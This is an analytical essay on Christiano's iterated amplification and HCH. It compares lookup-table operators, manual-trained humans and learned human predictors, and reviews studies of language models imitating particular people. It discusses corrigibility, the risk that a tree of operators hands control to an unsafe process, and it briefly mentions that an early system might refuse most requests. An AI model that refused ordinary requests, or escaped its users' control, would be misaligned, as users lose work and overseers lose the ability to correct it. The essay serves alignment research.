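This is probably the clearest case of a finite record completely replacing a person. The operator's behaviour was known in advance for infinitely many questions, and anyone could check it by reading a short program. The replacement worked because the rules for evaluating an expression are explicit and complete, and Elkins was implementing a known abstract machine for them. Two examples of judging a study would not replace a person in the same way, because the next study would involve something that neither example covered.

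Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* explains that caching can never fully automate the responses to new contexts without meta-execution. Even with labels, an operator who opens one and reads a new sentence faces an input that has no entry in the cache. With meta-execution, the new sentence arrives as a structure of familiar parts, so in principle every step could eventually come from the cache. Ought nevertheless proposed postponing meta-execution, because for a long period every ordinary action would require a large amount of work on deciding how to act, and that work could succeed only once the basic system ran smoothly. A cache that people fill in on demand also gives no assurance beforehand, because the designers can't predict its new entries while it is still growing.

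### Competitiveness and the hope for a small core

Even a table that reproduced a low-bandwidth operator perfectly might not be worth having. In a later online discussion of iterated amplification, one participant thought such an operator was unlikely to be competitive, meaning that developers could get a more capable system for a similar cost by training it another way. This participant preferred to let operators read more and to filter out strange inputs, and expected the human to leave the process early in any case, once the model had learned to split questions by itself. Another participant recalled that Christiano had been evenly divided between low-bandwidth operators and ones who read more.

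The objection is serious because a low-bandwidth operator can't use much of what a person knows but can't put into words. Christiano's reply addresses the amount of computation rather than the missing knowledge. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he says it is acceptable for the tree to be extremely slow, perhaps exponentially so, because X learns to give the tree's answers directly. A method too slow to run in full might still define a good target for training.

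Christiano has also tried to show that small inputs can be enough for a task that seems to need a view of the whole. Saunders quotes his account of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what is in a picture. One debater says it shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears, supports that with a claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on. If they disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano played three rounds and concluded that the honest debater could win quite easily, which he takes as strong evidence that amplification could classify images. Three informal rounds are weak evidence for that. The debaters could also see the whole picture, so they knew which ear to talk about, whereas a tree of low-bandwidth operators would have to find the ear first.

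Christiano ultimately wants a small universal core, meaning a limited set of simple questions whose answers from H, used repeatedly, are enough to reach any level of sophistication. A giant lookup table of those answers would then be the only human input the system needed. He describes the person behind such a table as an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. At his rate of 200,000 answers a year, a billion entries would take 5,000 person-years.

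If people can reach any level of sophistication, a core exists, because it could include every question a person can express in a lifetime. That core would be too large to enumerate, so the hope depends on finding a small one, which Christiano thinks requires a better understanding of intelligence. Very small cores exist for computation, where a universal Turing machine's table can have as few as a couple of dozen entries. But someone has to give such a machine its program, and a core of reasoning must also produce the program.

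Christiano expects the core to contain something like an automated version of how people try to answer deep questions, such as which decision theory is correct, rather than the answers themselves. In the same discussion, he agrees with Dai that a small core couldn't reliably detect ambiguities and errors at the start. It would have to gain that ability, and the ability to model its user, as the designers amplified it.

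Dai doubts this could happen early enough. A system built from a small core would lack most of the innate abilities people use to understand each other, so it would have to learn about its user from scratch. He suspects this takes more than human speed or intelligence. Until it reached that level, the system would either refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano replies that skill at modelling people will depend mainly on the trained model's capacity and what developers use it for, rather than on how the early rounds of amplification go. Their disagreement is partly empirical, and a core that someone could run would help a lot to settle it.

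When Christiano discussed the question, nobody had written down an explicit core. He thinks that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it will use an explicit core that people understand, and about a 50 per cent chance that it will use a messy one learned from humans. An explicit core would make the system much easier to analyse and perhaps to verify, since the designers could read the rules that every node follows. A messy core would be a record of what particular people did, including their unexplained habits.

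## A trained human with a manual, and why keep the human at all

A lookup table gives no answer for an input its makers left out, and a person who relies on good sense alone is hard to predict. In 2019, Saunders described an option between these two, in which designers write a manual on how to split questions, train a person to follow it, and study people trained this way until they know what such a person will do. He presented it as one of three ways to picture the human in HCH, because he thought the most natural picture gives people wrong intuitions about why HCH might be safe.

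### Three pictures of the human

The natural picture of the human is Bob, a worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Bob receives a question of reasonable length in ordinary language, thinks for a short time, then either answers it or writes subquestions for other workers and turns their replies into an answer. The case for safety is that Bob means well, reasons with ordinary human concepts, and has to write to the other workers in natural language, so someone could monitor the messages. One might hope that the reasoning of the whole tree then stays close to the ways people normally reason, and is less likely to produce an answer based on a serious misunderstanding of what they value.

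The second picture does not include Bob. Alice leads a team of AI safety researchers who write down 100 million queries that they claim capture all human reasoning. For each query, they also write the subquestions to ask and simple code to combine the replies. In HCH, a call to this table replaces the human. Alice's team decides what each entry should be instead of recording what some person did. The case for safety rests on the team's knowledge of AI safety, its proofs about the system's properties, and its demonstrations that the system works.

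In the third picture, Bob returns and carefully studies a manual that Alice's team has written on how to split questions corrigibly. He applies its rules while the team monitors the quality of his work. The team has also run many experiments with people like Bob, so it understands the range of strategies and outputs he will produce. Saunders describes Bob as effectively a compressed lookup table, used only because the full table is too large to write down. The case for safety again comes from the team's preparations, which now include a model of how Bob responds after reading the manual. If that model is wrong, the team's proofs don't apply to the real Bob.

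Saunders considers the Mechanical Turk picture incomplete. He would find it hard to trust a tree of well-meaning workers to keep growing without handing control, deliberately or by accident, to an unsafe computational process. Christiano also thinks the operator needs more than good sense. An existing person might manage if they were paranoid enough, but he mainly hopes for a better theory of what makes a system incorrigible.

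In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he gives an example of what an operator would have to know. The operator should never ask "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" They should ask for the fastest way to do it corrigibly, or ask for a method together with its pros and cons. A kind but untrained person would probably ask the first question. Alice's manual would contain advice of this sort, although Saunders leaves open how much of it a safe system needs.

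### What the team can learn by watching Bob

Alice's team watches people with the manual do a sample of tasks, finds that their outputs stay within a certain range, and concludes that Bob's outputs will stay within it on every task.

Suppose the team watches 10,000 tasks and every output is acceptable. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In the tree of 88,573 nodes, that still allows up to about 27 failures for each top-level question. Keeping the whole tree's risk below 1 per cent would take a failure rate below one in nine million, and to show that with the same confidence, the team would have to watch about 27 million tasks without a failure. At 15 minutes a task, this is about 4,000 person-years, roughly a quarter of what a table with 10⁸ entries would take. The result would also apply only to tasks and people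 like those sampled.

Sampling alone is therefore not enough. The team also needs a reason to expect that Bob will treat the unseen cases like the seen ones. The manual should provide one because he applies the same written rules each time, but it does so only where those rules determine what he does.

Saunders offers an analogy with translation. Writing down the German translation of every possible ten-word English sentence would take too much space and time, but we can train people to translate any of them. This is probably the best evidence that training can replace an enormous table. Examiners test translators on a few passages and then trust them with others.

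But examiners learn only that the translations will probably be good, not what they will be. Take the sentence "My brother says that you are waiting at the bank." German has three common words for "you", depending on how many people are addressed and how formally, and different words for a bank that holds money and the bank of a river. Those two words can therefore be translated in six ways, each right in some context. A manual could tell translators to use the formal "you" whenever they are in doubt, which would make their output easier to predict but sometimes wrong, for instance in a letter to a child.

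The analogy is also weaker for Alice than for a language school. Examiners who know German can recognise a good translation they would never have thought of, but nobody can yet recognise a corrigible way to split a question with the same confidence. The manual is supposed to make Bob reliable for reasons the team understands. Translators owe most of their skill to years of contact with two languages rather than to a manual, and nobody wrote down what makes them reliable.

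Misprints are a smaller test of a table against a human with a manual. If a subquestion reads "Did the researchers assign students to groups at randon?", Bob can tell that the last word should be "random" and continue, but a table with no entry for that exact string returns nothing. In an online discussion of Saunders's three pictures, one participant mentioned this as an advantage of the manual, but suggested that the table's makers could match it by automatically adding misspelt versions of each question. Replacing one of the 47 letters in this question gives 47 × 25 = 1,175 variants, so a table of 10⁸ questions of this length would grow to more than 10¹¹ entries. A program could generate them without any human work.

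A misprint can also change the meaning. Suppose the summary of the caffeine study contains the sentence "The students were now told which drink contained caffeine." Researchers normally hide this from participants, so "now" may well be a misprint for "not". If it isn't, the study has a serious flaw. One careful reader will correct the word, another will take the sentence as written, and a third will write a subquestion to find out. The manual could tell Bob to respond to what the writer evidently meant, but he would still have to decide what that was. The makers of a table face the same difficulty, since the suggestion was to add only misspellings that leave the meaning unchanged, and someone has to judge which ones do.

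Alice's team can predict what Bob will do with "randon" even if the manual never mentions spelling, because almost anyone who reads English would do the same. The team needs to have watched people handle very similar sentences before it can predict what he will do with "now".

### The dilemma

Dai raised the main objection to the table and the manual soon after Saunders described them. He recalled a reason for optimism about Christiano's approach from Daniel Dewey, who had written an assessment of AI safety research. Dewey's reason was that an AI system that learns to reason in ways people endorse should cope better with unanticipated problems, because researchers don't have to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build it. Dai asked whether the table, and Bob to the extent that he merely unpacks a table, would lose this advantage, since Alice's team would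 have to notice every problem in advance if it decided everything in advance.

The objection becomes a dilemma when we ask what Bob contributes. If the manual fully determines his behaviour, a program could replace him, as a machine could replace Turing's human computer, and the team must foresee every case. This is the foresight problem. If Bob adds his own judgement, he may handle cases the team missed, but then the team did not predict what he would do. This is the judgement problem.

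Suppose the manual says that a study is flawed unless the researchers assigned students at random. Bob receives a study in which the researchers tossed a coin to decide which of two classes would get caffeine. The study passes if Bob applies the rule literally. If he uses his own judgment, he notices that the two classes may have had different teachers, and that a single coin toss does little to make them comparable. He then calls the study flawed, which is the better answer. But the freedom to depart from the manual would also let him reject a study because he distrusts its funder, and the team couldn't predict from the manual which of these he would do.

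Both sides of the dilemma are slightly overstated. Plain instructions can settle what people do without being detailed enough to program from, because people share an understanding of the words. Judgement is also sometimes predictable, as the misspelt "random" shows. So there are tasks for which nobody could write the program, but almost everyone with the manual would respond alike. Saunders's proposal has a good chance of working on these tasks. How common they are is an empirical question, but they are probably more common in spelling and simple reading than in questions about what a user would want.

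Another participant in the same discussion remarked that the table and the manual both sound like "good old-fashioned AI", meaning systems built from rules that people write by hand. On this view, HCH would do little to explain how to specify an AI system's goals. The reply was that thinking in terms of HCH might make it easier to specify such a set of rules safely, but that this is hard to argue rigorously until someone has written a specification that others can examine.

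### Knowledge that people can use but not state

Dai argues that Bob can't use all his tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people can use but can't put into words, when he only sees small inputs. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he compares a human skill to the connection weights deep inside a neural network. The only way to access such a skill is to give the person the kind of input they learned it from. If designers cut a sentence into pieces and give each piece to a different operator, no operator can apply everything they know about translation.

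Splitting a task draws on three abilities: understanding the request, competence (knowing how to carry it out) and corrigibility. Dai thinks people mostly can't explain these abilities. He can name the steps he takes when he tries to be corrigible, but he can't say how he does them. He builds a model of the user from the available information and his general expectations about people, and uses it to interpret the request. He then looks for an action that fits the request, respects the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control.

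He fears that the operator would be overly literal as a result. Natural language is full of ambiguity, and someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence has two meanings. An operator who sees only fragments would misread requests without knowing it, so telling them to ask whenever a request is ambiguous would not help. In the "bank" example, an operator who had learned only the financial sense of the word would not know to ask which sense was meant.

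A commenter on *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that most people can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike, yet can't say what the differences are. If they can't name the features, they can't write subquestions about them. By contrast, Christiano's game, in which an honest debater argues that a picture shows a cat, works because people can name features such as "pointed ears".

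Saunders replied to Dai that the relevant question is whether a community of AI researchers, with a long time to think, could train a person so well that this person and a group of assistants would find an ambiguity, not whether an operator could spot it alone in 15 minutes. He granted that this seems hard and might fail, and he wanted experiments such as Ought's to settle it. Under this proposal, the difficult thinking happens when the manual is prepared rather than when the operator answers, which is also the idea behind Bob.

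In the same discussion, Dai asked whether the operators would be anything more than "human transistors". If they can't use their own ability to model people or notice ambiguity, they only carry out mechanical steps. The researchers would need an algorithm for modelling a user and finding errors in the model, and anyone who had that algorithm could run it on a computer. Dai couldn't think of any way to train operators to do this from small inputs that didn't amount to telling them to execute hand-written code. He too wanted to see experiments.

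This objection is strongest against low-bandwidth operators. Someone who reads the whole request can use tacit knowledge, so they aren't comparable to a transistor, but the designers can't list everything they might read. One participant in that discussion saw a trade-off. Giving operators more information could make the system generally competent, but it might start to optimise for outcomes the user would reject. Heavily restricting their inputs could avoid that risk but leave the operators too incompetent to keep the user in control. The participant did not know whether some point in between would be both safe and competent enough.

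Another commenter on *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* defended explicit reasoning, pointing out that people already solve many problems in explicit steps, as in mathematics, and often do better that way than by intuition. They expected explicit reasoning to be far more predictable than intuitive judgement, and guessed that with very large budgets it could outperform intuition on enough kinds of problem. After more thought they became less confident, having come to expect that the tasks would be tiny and would need so much structure around them that people might find the result close to incomprehensible. If so, the tree as a whole would be very hard to follow even though each operator was easy to predict.

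### The impoverished overseer

Christiano accepts much of Dai's point about translation, that people who can access an ability only by using it have no hope of breaking the task down. He proposes breaking tasks down anyway and accepting that the system will lose some abilities.

For translation, no operator would see the whole sentence, and the quality would fall. After enough rounds, the system might contain no knowledge of French and have to rely on advice such as consulting a dictionary. The operator at the bottom of this system is Christiano's "impoverished overseer".

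Christiano thinks this may be acceptable if the impoverished overseer's answers still form a universal core and the system learns a good policy for using outside information, including human expertise. A system that couldn't draw on H's French could study texts and consult translators, then store what it learned in a form it could use later. He acknowledges that the system would still have to weigh each outside source's benefits against its risks, but he thinks this approach may separate that problem from the problem of training the system.

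Dai made two objections to this in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. If the operators do little beyond carrying out literal instructions, it isn't clear why the system should learn French through them rather than by ordinary machine learning. Learning from outside experts also brings back the original difficulty, because the system might learn from corrupted experts if it takes in what they say in large pieces, and it misses much of what they know if it takes in only small ones.

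A related online discussion considered how such a system might improve. A programmer debugging translation software can check whether each function's output sounds right, but operators who see only fragments can't make that judgment. One suggestion was that they start from a step whose correct result they already know, and another was that they learn from feedback on the system's actions. For example, an operator in a system working near a vase might search a shared database for facts about vases and find nothing. The vase breaks, and the system receives negative feedback. The operators then have to work out that the system would have chosen better if the database had said that vases can break, and add that fact. This approach depends largely on whether literal-minded operators could identify the right fact, since many other missing facts might also explain the bad result.

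Christiano aims only for a safe counterpart to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. He grants that learning from human experts raises different problems, some of which may not have clean answers. One participant in another discussion objected that users will expect a safe system to perform as well as a less cautious version of the same method. By that standard, iterated amplification might be safe if designers split tasks finely, or highly capable if they don't, but not both.

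Giving the operator less to work with helps with the judgement problem by leaving little room for judgement. But whoever writes the manual then has to anticipate more, because Bob can no longer make up for what it lacks.

### What the human still adds

The simplest reason to keep Bob is that a manual is easier to write than a program. An instruction such as "check how many students dropped out" takes one line, and a person will recognise the number whether it is labelled "attrition" or "students who did not finish". For most of the history of computing, a programmer would have needed to anticipate such wordings, so the team might use a person even if the manual settles everything that matters. Using a person doesn't solve the foresight problem, since a rule that nobody thought of is missing from the manual too. The advantage has also shrunk because language models can now follow plain instructions,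 although the team would then have to predict the model instead of Bob.

Plain language can also introduce errors. One participant in the discussion of Saunders's scenarios worried that errors would build up, as in Chinese whispers, because each person understands words slightly differently. Someone replied that the manual could include definitions and examples. Writing these might take a lot of care. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, one participant reported that they and Saunders had both misread Christiano's warning against asking which behaviour is best according to the user's values, and guessed that over 80 per cent of readers had too. Both had assumed that the user's values would come with a measure of uncertainty. Christiano called his original wording sloppy, offered a better one, and remarked that people had probably misunderstood the new version as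 well. A hired worker might do worse than these participants, who knew the subject and were discussing it at length, though a real manual would go through many more drafts.

People can also repair small faults, and this does address the foresight problem, because the team doesn't have to foresee every misprint or clumsy sentence if Bob can work out what the writer meant. Making repairs leaves him somewhat less predictable, though not much where nearly everyone would make the same repair. The participant who gave the example of typos added that low-bandwidth operators can do only a limited amount of this, because an input of a few words gives them little context for noticing a mistake.

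The same participant compared Alice's task with "highly reliable agent design", a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) research programme that sought a rigorous theory of how an AI system should reason. That theory would be far shorter than Alice's table. The team can make a long table safer by adding entries, such as a thousand different questions that check whether an answer makes sense. A bad entry then needn't ruin the result if others catch it. But the team still needs processes that can correct any way the reasoning might go wrong, so the participant judged the task possibly easier than MIRI's but still tricky.

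Christiano gives two further replies to the "human transistors" objection and thinks the first matters more. The first is that the designers may be able to write an algorithm that is correct but extremely slow, which amplification could turn into something competitive. In a worked example of this from a related discussion, the task is to find a string of binary digits that passes some test. Trying every string of length d takes up to 2ᵈ attempts, or about a million for d = 20.

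1. The designers run the search on short strings, where trying everything is affordable.
2. They train a model to find the answers directly. To do this quickly, the model has to pick up shortcuts, such as which strings are not worth trying.
3. They run the search on slightly longer strings and use the trained model to skip unpromising parts.
4. They train a new model on those results and repeat.

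AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go and chess, works in a similar way. It explores a small part of a huge tree of possible moves, trains a network on the results, and uses the network to guide the next search.

One participant doubted that the shortcuts would carry over. Suppose the model has learned that the first digit is usually 1 when the problem has a certain feature. The model can't output this rule, so an operator facing a longer string can't apply it and still has to ask for a full search of the strings that start with 0 and then of those that start with 1. A possible remedy is to also train the model to estimate how likely a search from a given partial string is to succeed. The operator can then try the more promising half first. This would speed up the average case but not the worst case, and such estimates may not capture some shortcuts.

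As a reply to the dilemma, the argument fully accepts the foresight problem. Dai pointed out in the same discussion that if the designers already have the algorithm, they can use it as H and don't need a human. Christiano didn't dispute this. He put the chance of an explicit core at about 50 per cent, if amplification works at all, and that estimate applies to this case. Dai added that designers could speed up the algorithm in some other way, perhaps one better suited to it. Christiano knew of no other proposal that could keep up with deep reinforcement learning, the method he wants to compete with.

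In the other half of Christiano's estimate, the core is messy and the human is indispensable. The judgement problem then returns, because nobody has written down what the human does. Christiano sees a significant risk that he will become very pessimistic about the "pure" version of his approach, and he expects that doubts about the "messy" version would then be very hard to settle in advance. An operator with a manual, whose behaviour designers understand but can't program, falls between the two cases, and Christiano's estimate doesn't count that case separately.

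His second reply answers the question "why not just implement the algorithms in a computer?" by saying that even people who see only small inputs have much more expressive power than anything a programmer could write by hand. A reader can respond sensibly to a few words such as "broken promise" without a programmer defining them. But this extra power comes from what people know without being told, so the team has to observe how they use that knowledge. With 10⁸ inputs, the team could in principle check every response. The reply is therefore most convincing where the table argument also applies, with Bob supplying the entries and the team checking them.

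The team might also get help with foresight. A commenter on *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* suggested using a tree of high-bandwidth operators to work out the rules for low-bandwidth ones, in case unaided people aren't clever enough to do it. Others asked whether this would be secure, because if some input had corrupted the high-bandwidth tree, its output might corrupt the people who checked it. One reply was that a tree of 10²⁰ operators might be very likely to fail, while one of 10¹⁵ might be safe and still large enough to write good rules. Those numbers are only illustrations, and no one knows how large a tree the job would take.

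The remaining reply is that the team never needed to predict Bob exactly. Saunders wrote that Alice's team understands the *space* of outputs that Bob will produce, which suggests that Bob has some freedom within a permitted range. Let M(x) be the set of outputs that the manual permits for input x, and let G(x) be the set of acceptable outputs, as before. If everything in M(x) is also in G(x), Bob may choose any output in M(x), and the team only has to predict that he will stay within that set. In the toast example, the manual could require that every request for a method also ask for its pros and cons, and leave the wording to Bob.

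This is the best answer to the judgement problem, because the team can benefit from Bob's judgement without forecasting it. How well it works depends on the limits the manual sets. A program can check some limits, such as the length of a subquestion or whether it contains a required phrase, and block any output that breaks them. This keeps Bob's output within the permitted range, but a subquestion can contain the phrase "pros and cons" and still steer towards a bad plan. Other limits, such as "do not ask for a plan that would take control away from the user", are closer to what the team cares about. But Bob has to judge which plans would do that, so the team again has to predict his judgement, though on a narrower question.

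## Training a model to predict the human

Designers who can't predict what a human operator, H, will do may still be able to train a model that can. Christiano and colleagues included such a model, the human predictor H′, to save the human's time, but it also changes the problem of predictability. H′ is a program that can start every task in the same state, so it is a stochastic function, at least until someone retrains it. It is still uncertain how closely H′ matches H.

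### How the predictor works

Four processes run at the same time.

1. H answers questions with the help of X, and the system stores the transcript of each round.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts. It learns to predict everything that H wrote, which means each subquestion Qᵢ and the final answer A. It doesn't have to predict the replies Aᵢ, because X supplies those.
3. H′ takes H's place on new questions. It writes the subquestions, X replies, and H′ writes the answer. The system keeps only the pair (Q, A).
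4. X trains on these pairs.

X therefore learns from Amplifyᴴ′(X) and never from H directly. If H′ differs systematically from H, X will learn the difference, and the ideal limit of training will be the HCH tree with H′ in place of H at every node.

Because X's replies change as it improves, Christiano and colleagues keep collecting transcripts and updating H′ throughout training. An H′ trained only on early transcripts could predict how H responds to nonsense, but not how H responds to replies that are mostly right and whose errors are harder to spot.

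Another mismatch comes from H′'s own output. In the transcripts, H's second subquestion always follows H's own first one, but when H′ works alone, its second subquestion follows whatever it wrote first. If that first subquestion was slightly unlike anything H would have written, H′ is already in a situation the transcripts don't cover, and its next step may be worse. New transcripts from H don't fully correct this, because H never starts from one of H′'s mistakes.

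### Five tasks with a program in place of the human

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five tasks:

- applying a permutation of 64 numbers many times over;
- finding the value of one variable in a list of 64 assignments that refer to each other;
- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern;
- finding the distance between two points in a network;
- finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

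X sees all the data for a task, such as the whole permutation. H and H′ see only the questions and replies.

Suppose the question is where the number 7 ends up after five applications of a permutation σ. H follows a fixed recipe of applying σ twice, then twice more, then once. H asks for σ²(7) and gets 31, asks for σ²(31) and gets 12, asks for σ(12) and gets 50, and answers 50. To imitate H, H′ has to learn to halve the number of applications and copy each reply into the next subquestion, but it doesn't need to know anything about σ. X has to learn to give the answer in one step for any permutation, which is much harder.

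The scheme called on H between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task, while a model that learned directly from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 responses a year, one person could answer 24,000 calls in about six weeks, but ten million examples would take 50 years. X learned the tasks almost as quickly as the directly trained model, though each question took about twice as much computation.

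In the shortest-path task, the hand-written program that stood in for H made some random choices, so H′ had to imitate a stochastic operator. But the program had no memory of earlier tasks and no unstated knowledge. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether a model could learn "messy real world decompositions". They expected this to take far more data and perhaps a high-quality language model as H′. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the work that using an actual human would introduce complications, and left that for later.

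### How well language models predict particular people

Several groups have now measured how well language models predict what a particular person will say. None of these studies involves splitting questions, but they give some idea of how well H′ might predict a real person.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate the person, and asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. The participants also answered these questions twice, two weeks apart.

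In 2026 the team revised the paper under the title *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. This version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, drops questions that overlap with the interview, and also gives the model the person's answers to other survey questions.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They used most of the answers to build a "digital twin" of each person, a language model with those answers in its prompt. The twins then predicted how the people had responded to classic experiments on biased judgement and to a set of shopping choices. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited members of the same sample back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part.

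| Study | Task | Model's score | Baseline | Same person, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, first version | 177 survey questions, exact answer | 68.85% | 27.03% (random guessing) | 81.25% |
| Park and colleagues, revised version | 150 survey questions, exact answer | 72.8% | 59.3% (the sample's most common answer) | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 17 experiments and choice tasks, partial credit | 71.72% | 59.17% (random guessing) | 81.72% |
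| Peng and colleagues | 161 outcomes from new studies, partial credit | 74.8% | 73.4% (same model, no personal data) | Not reported |

The scores can't be compared across rows. With partial credit, a prediction of 6 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83 if the person answered 5, so even random guesses score well.

Peng and colleagues' result is the least encouraging. With over 500 of a person's answers, the model did hardly better than with none, and no better than with 14 demographic facts (74.6 per cent). Its predictions tracked differences between people only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20. The model was mostly predicting what people have in common. They also tried several other models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation was 0.23.

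Personal information was much more useful in the revised study by Park and colleagues. Demographic facts alone gave 60.4 per cent accuracy, about the same as always choosing the most common answer, while interviews and survey answers together added 12 points. The contrast with Peng and colleagues may be partly due to the newer model and partly to the questions. Opinions on politics and religion are related to one another, and participants had directly stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews. When the same participants played economic games for real money, the extra information did not improve the predictions. The model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone and 0.21 for the participants' own repeat choices.

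A predictor can also learn from large numbers of recorded decisions, which is closer to how H′ learns. In *Centaur* (2024), published in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B using a dataset of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They trained it on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what people actually chose. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. On a geometric average, they gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent respectively.

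Centaur's input for each prediction includes the person's earlier choices, and so some of what the person remembers. It also beat Llama on kinds of experiment that were not in its training data. But on logical reasoning problems based on the American law school admission test, it scored 1.65, which is equivalent to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 19 per cent. If those problems kept the test's usual five options, this is no better than guessing at random. Judging whether a study has a flaw is probably closer to these problems than to most of the choices Centaur learned from.

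Binz and colleagues also had Centaur continue from its own earlier choices in three experiments, as H′ does when it replaces H, and found that its behaviour was distributed much like people's. Good next-step prediction doesn't guarantee this. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) evaluated Centaur's predictions and its self-generated behaviour separately in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

### How a person's own consistency limits prediction

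People don't always give the same answer twice, so a model can miss an answer without having misunderstood the person. To allow for this, Park and colleagues divide the model's accuracy by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers. In the first version of the study, this gives

68.85% / 81.25% ≈ 0.85.

A normalised accuracy of 1 would mean that the model predicts people's answers as well as their own repeat answers do. The figure of 0.85 does not mean that the model accounts for 85 per cent of the information about a person, because random guessing can also score high. In Toubia and colleagues' study, random guessing gets a normalised score of 59.17 / 81.72 ≈ 0.72, compared with about 0.88 for the twins.

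It is more informative to ask how far the model gets from a simple baseline towards the person's own consistency. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the normalised accuracy is 72.8 / 79.5 ≈ 0.92, while the distance covered from the most common answer is

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67.

The model therefore captures about two-thirds of what it could gain by this standard.

Repeat agreement isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy, however. Take the stochastic operator from earlier, whose three possible responses to the caffeine study have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two independent responses from this operator match with probability

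0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

A model that always predicts the likeliest response, the question about random assignment, is right 70 per cent of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.70 / 0.54 ≈ 1.3. In general, if c is the repeat agreement and a is the highest accuracy that any predictor can achieve from the same input, then

c ≤ a ≤ √c.

To see why, let p₁, p₂, … be the probabilities of the possible outputs. The best predictor always picks the most likely output, so a = max pᵢ. The agreement rate is c = Σ pᵢ². This sum can't exceed max pᵢ, because it is an average of the pᵢ weighted by the pᵢ. It is also at least (max pᵢ)², because that is one of its terms. The same bounds hold for averages over many questions. With c = 79.5 per cent, the limit on exact prediction is between 79.5 and 89.2 per cent.

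These bounds assume that the two answers are independent and come from the same distribution. Someone who remembers their first answer will agree with it too often, which makes the limit look higher than it is. If they change their mind between the two answers, they will agree too rarely, and a model could then predict the first set of answers better than the bounds allow. Anyone reporting self-consistency should therefore state how much time passed between the answers and what happened during it.

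The operator example also shows that exact matching is a poor way to score H′. A model that faithfully reproduces the operator's proportions scores only 54 per cent, while one that always asks about random assignment scores 70. Scoring the probabilities, as Binz and colleagues do, avoids this problem because a model gets the best expected score when its probabilities equal the operator's. Twins already tend to be too uniform. In Peng and colleagues' studies, their answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

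### From survey answers to subquestions

The survey questions in the first study by Park and colleagues had 3.7 options on average, whereas H can write any sentence. If H splits the same question twice, the wording will probably differ, so exact repeat agreement could be close to zero even if H has the same plan both times. Dividing the model's accuracy by that agreement would not give a useful figure unless someone first sorts the possible outputs into groups that count as the same. "Was the assignment random?" and "How did the researchers form the groups?" might belong together, or the designers might separate them because the second invites a longer reply. Broader groups raise both the model's accuracy and H's self-consistency, so the designers should fix the groups before looking at the results.

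Survey questions are also mostly about opinions that people already hold, whereas H has to respond to a particular study or a particular reply from X, and may never have thought about anything like it. Among the evidence above, the closest comparisons to H's task are the new studies by Peng and colleagues and the logical reasoning problems, and the models did poorly on both. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to accept whichever option is already selected, in a classic version of the experiment that their training data probably described, but none in a new version. Testing H′ on well-known examples could therefore hide a similar weakness on new material.

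In other respects H′ has an easier task than a digital twin. A survey researcher needs the model to tell people apart, but designers may be content with a model of the role. If a manual makes operators nearly interchangeable, H′ only has to predict what someone with that manual would do, and it can read the manual itself. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) sets a similarly modest standard for twins, requiring only that a similar person could have behaved the same way. H′ would also learn from many records of the actual task. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 without such training. H′ would not have quite this advantage, because it has to predict answers to questions that no operator has answered yet.

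Twins also tend to know more and answer more rationally than the people they model. Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries are in the United Nations. People's guesses shifted towards a number they had just seen, while 98.8 per cent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. When offered a vaccine with a 5 per cent risk of death against a flu with a 10 per cent risk, about 45 per cent of people refused it, but only 4 per cent of twins did. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern across several of their new studies. Neither richer information nor further training reduced this tendency in Park and colleagues' economic games.

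An H′ built from a language model may know things that the operator doesn't, which is a more serious problem than losing a few points of accuracy. Suppose an operator would ask when a trial took place. H′ might know the date and answer straight away. Its answer could well be better than the operator's, but the tree would no longer contain only the reasoning that the designers had studied. The problem would be worst for low-bandwidth oversight, which is meant to limit what can influence an operator, because H′ would bring everything the language model had learned in its earlier training to every node, however short the inputs were. Designers could avoid this by training H′ from scratch, as in the 2018 experiments, but it would then lack the general knowledge of language that makes real transcripts learnable.

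### Whether an accurate predictor provides understanding

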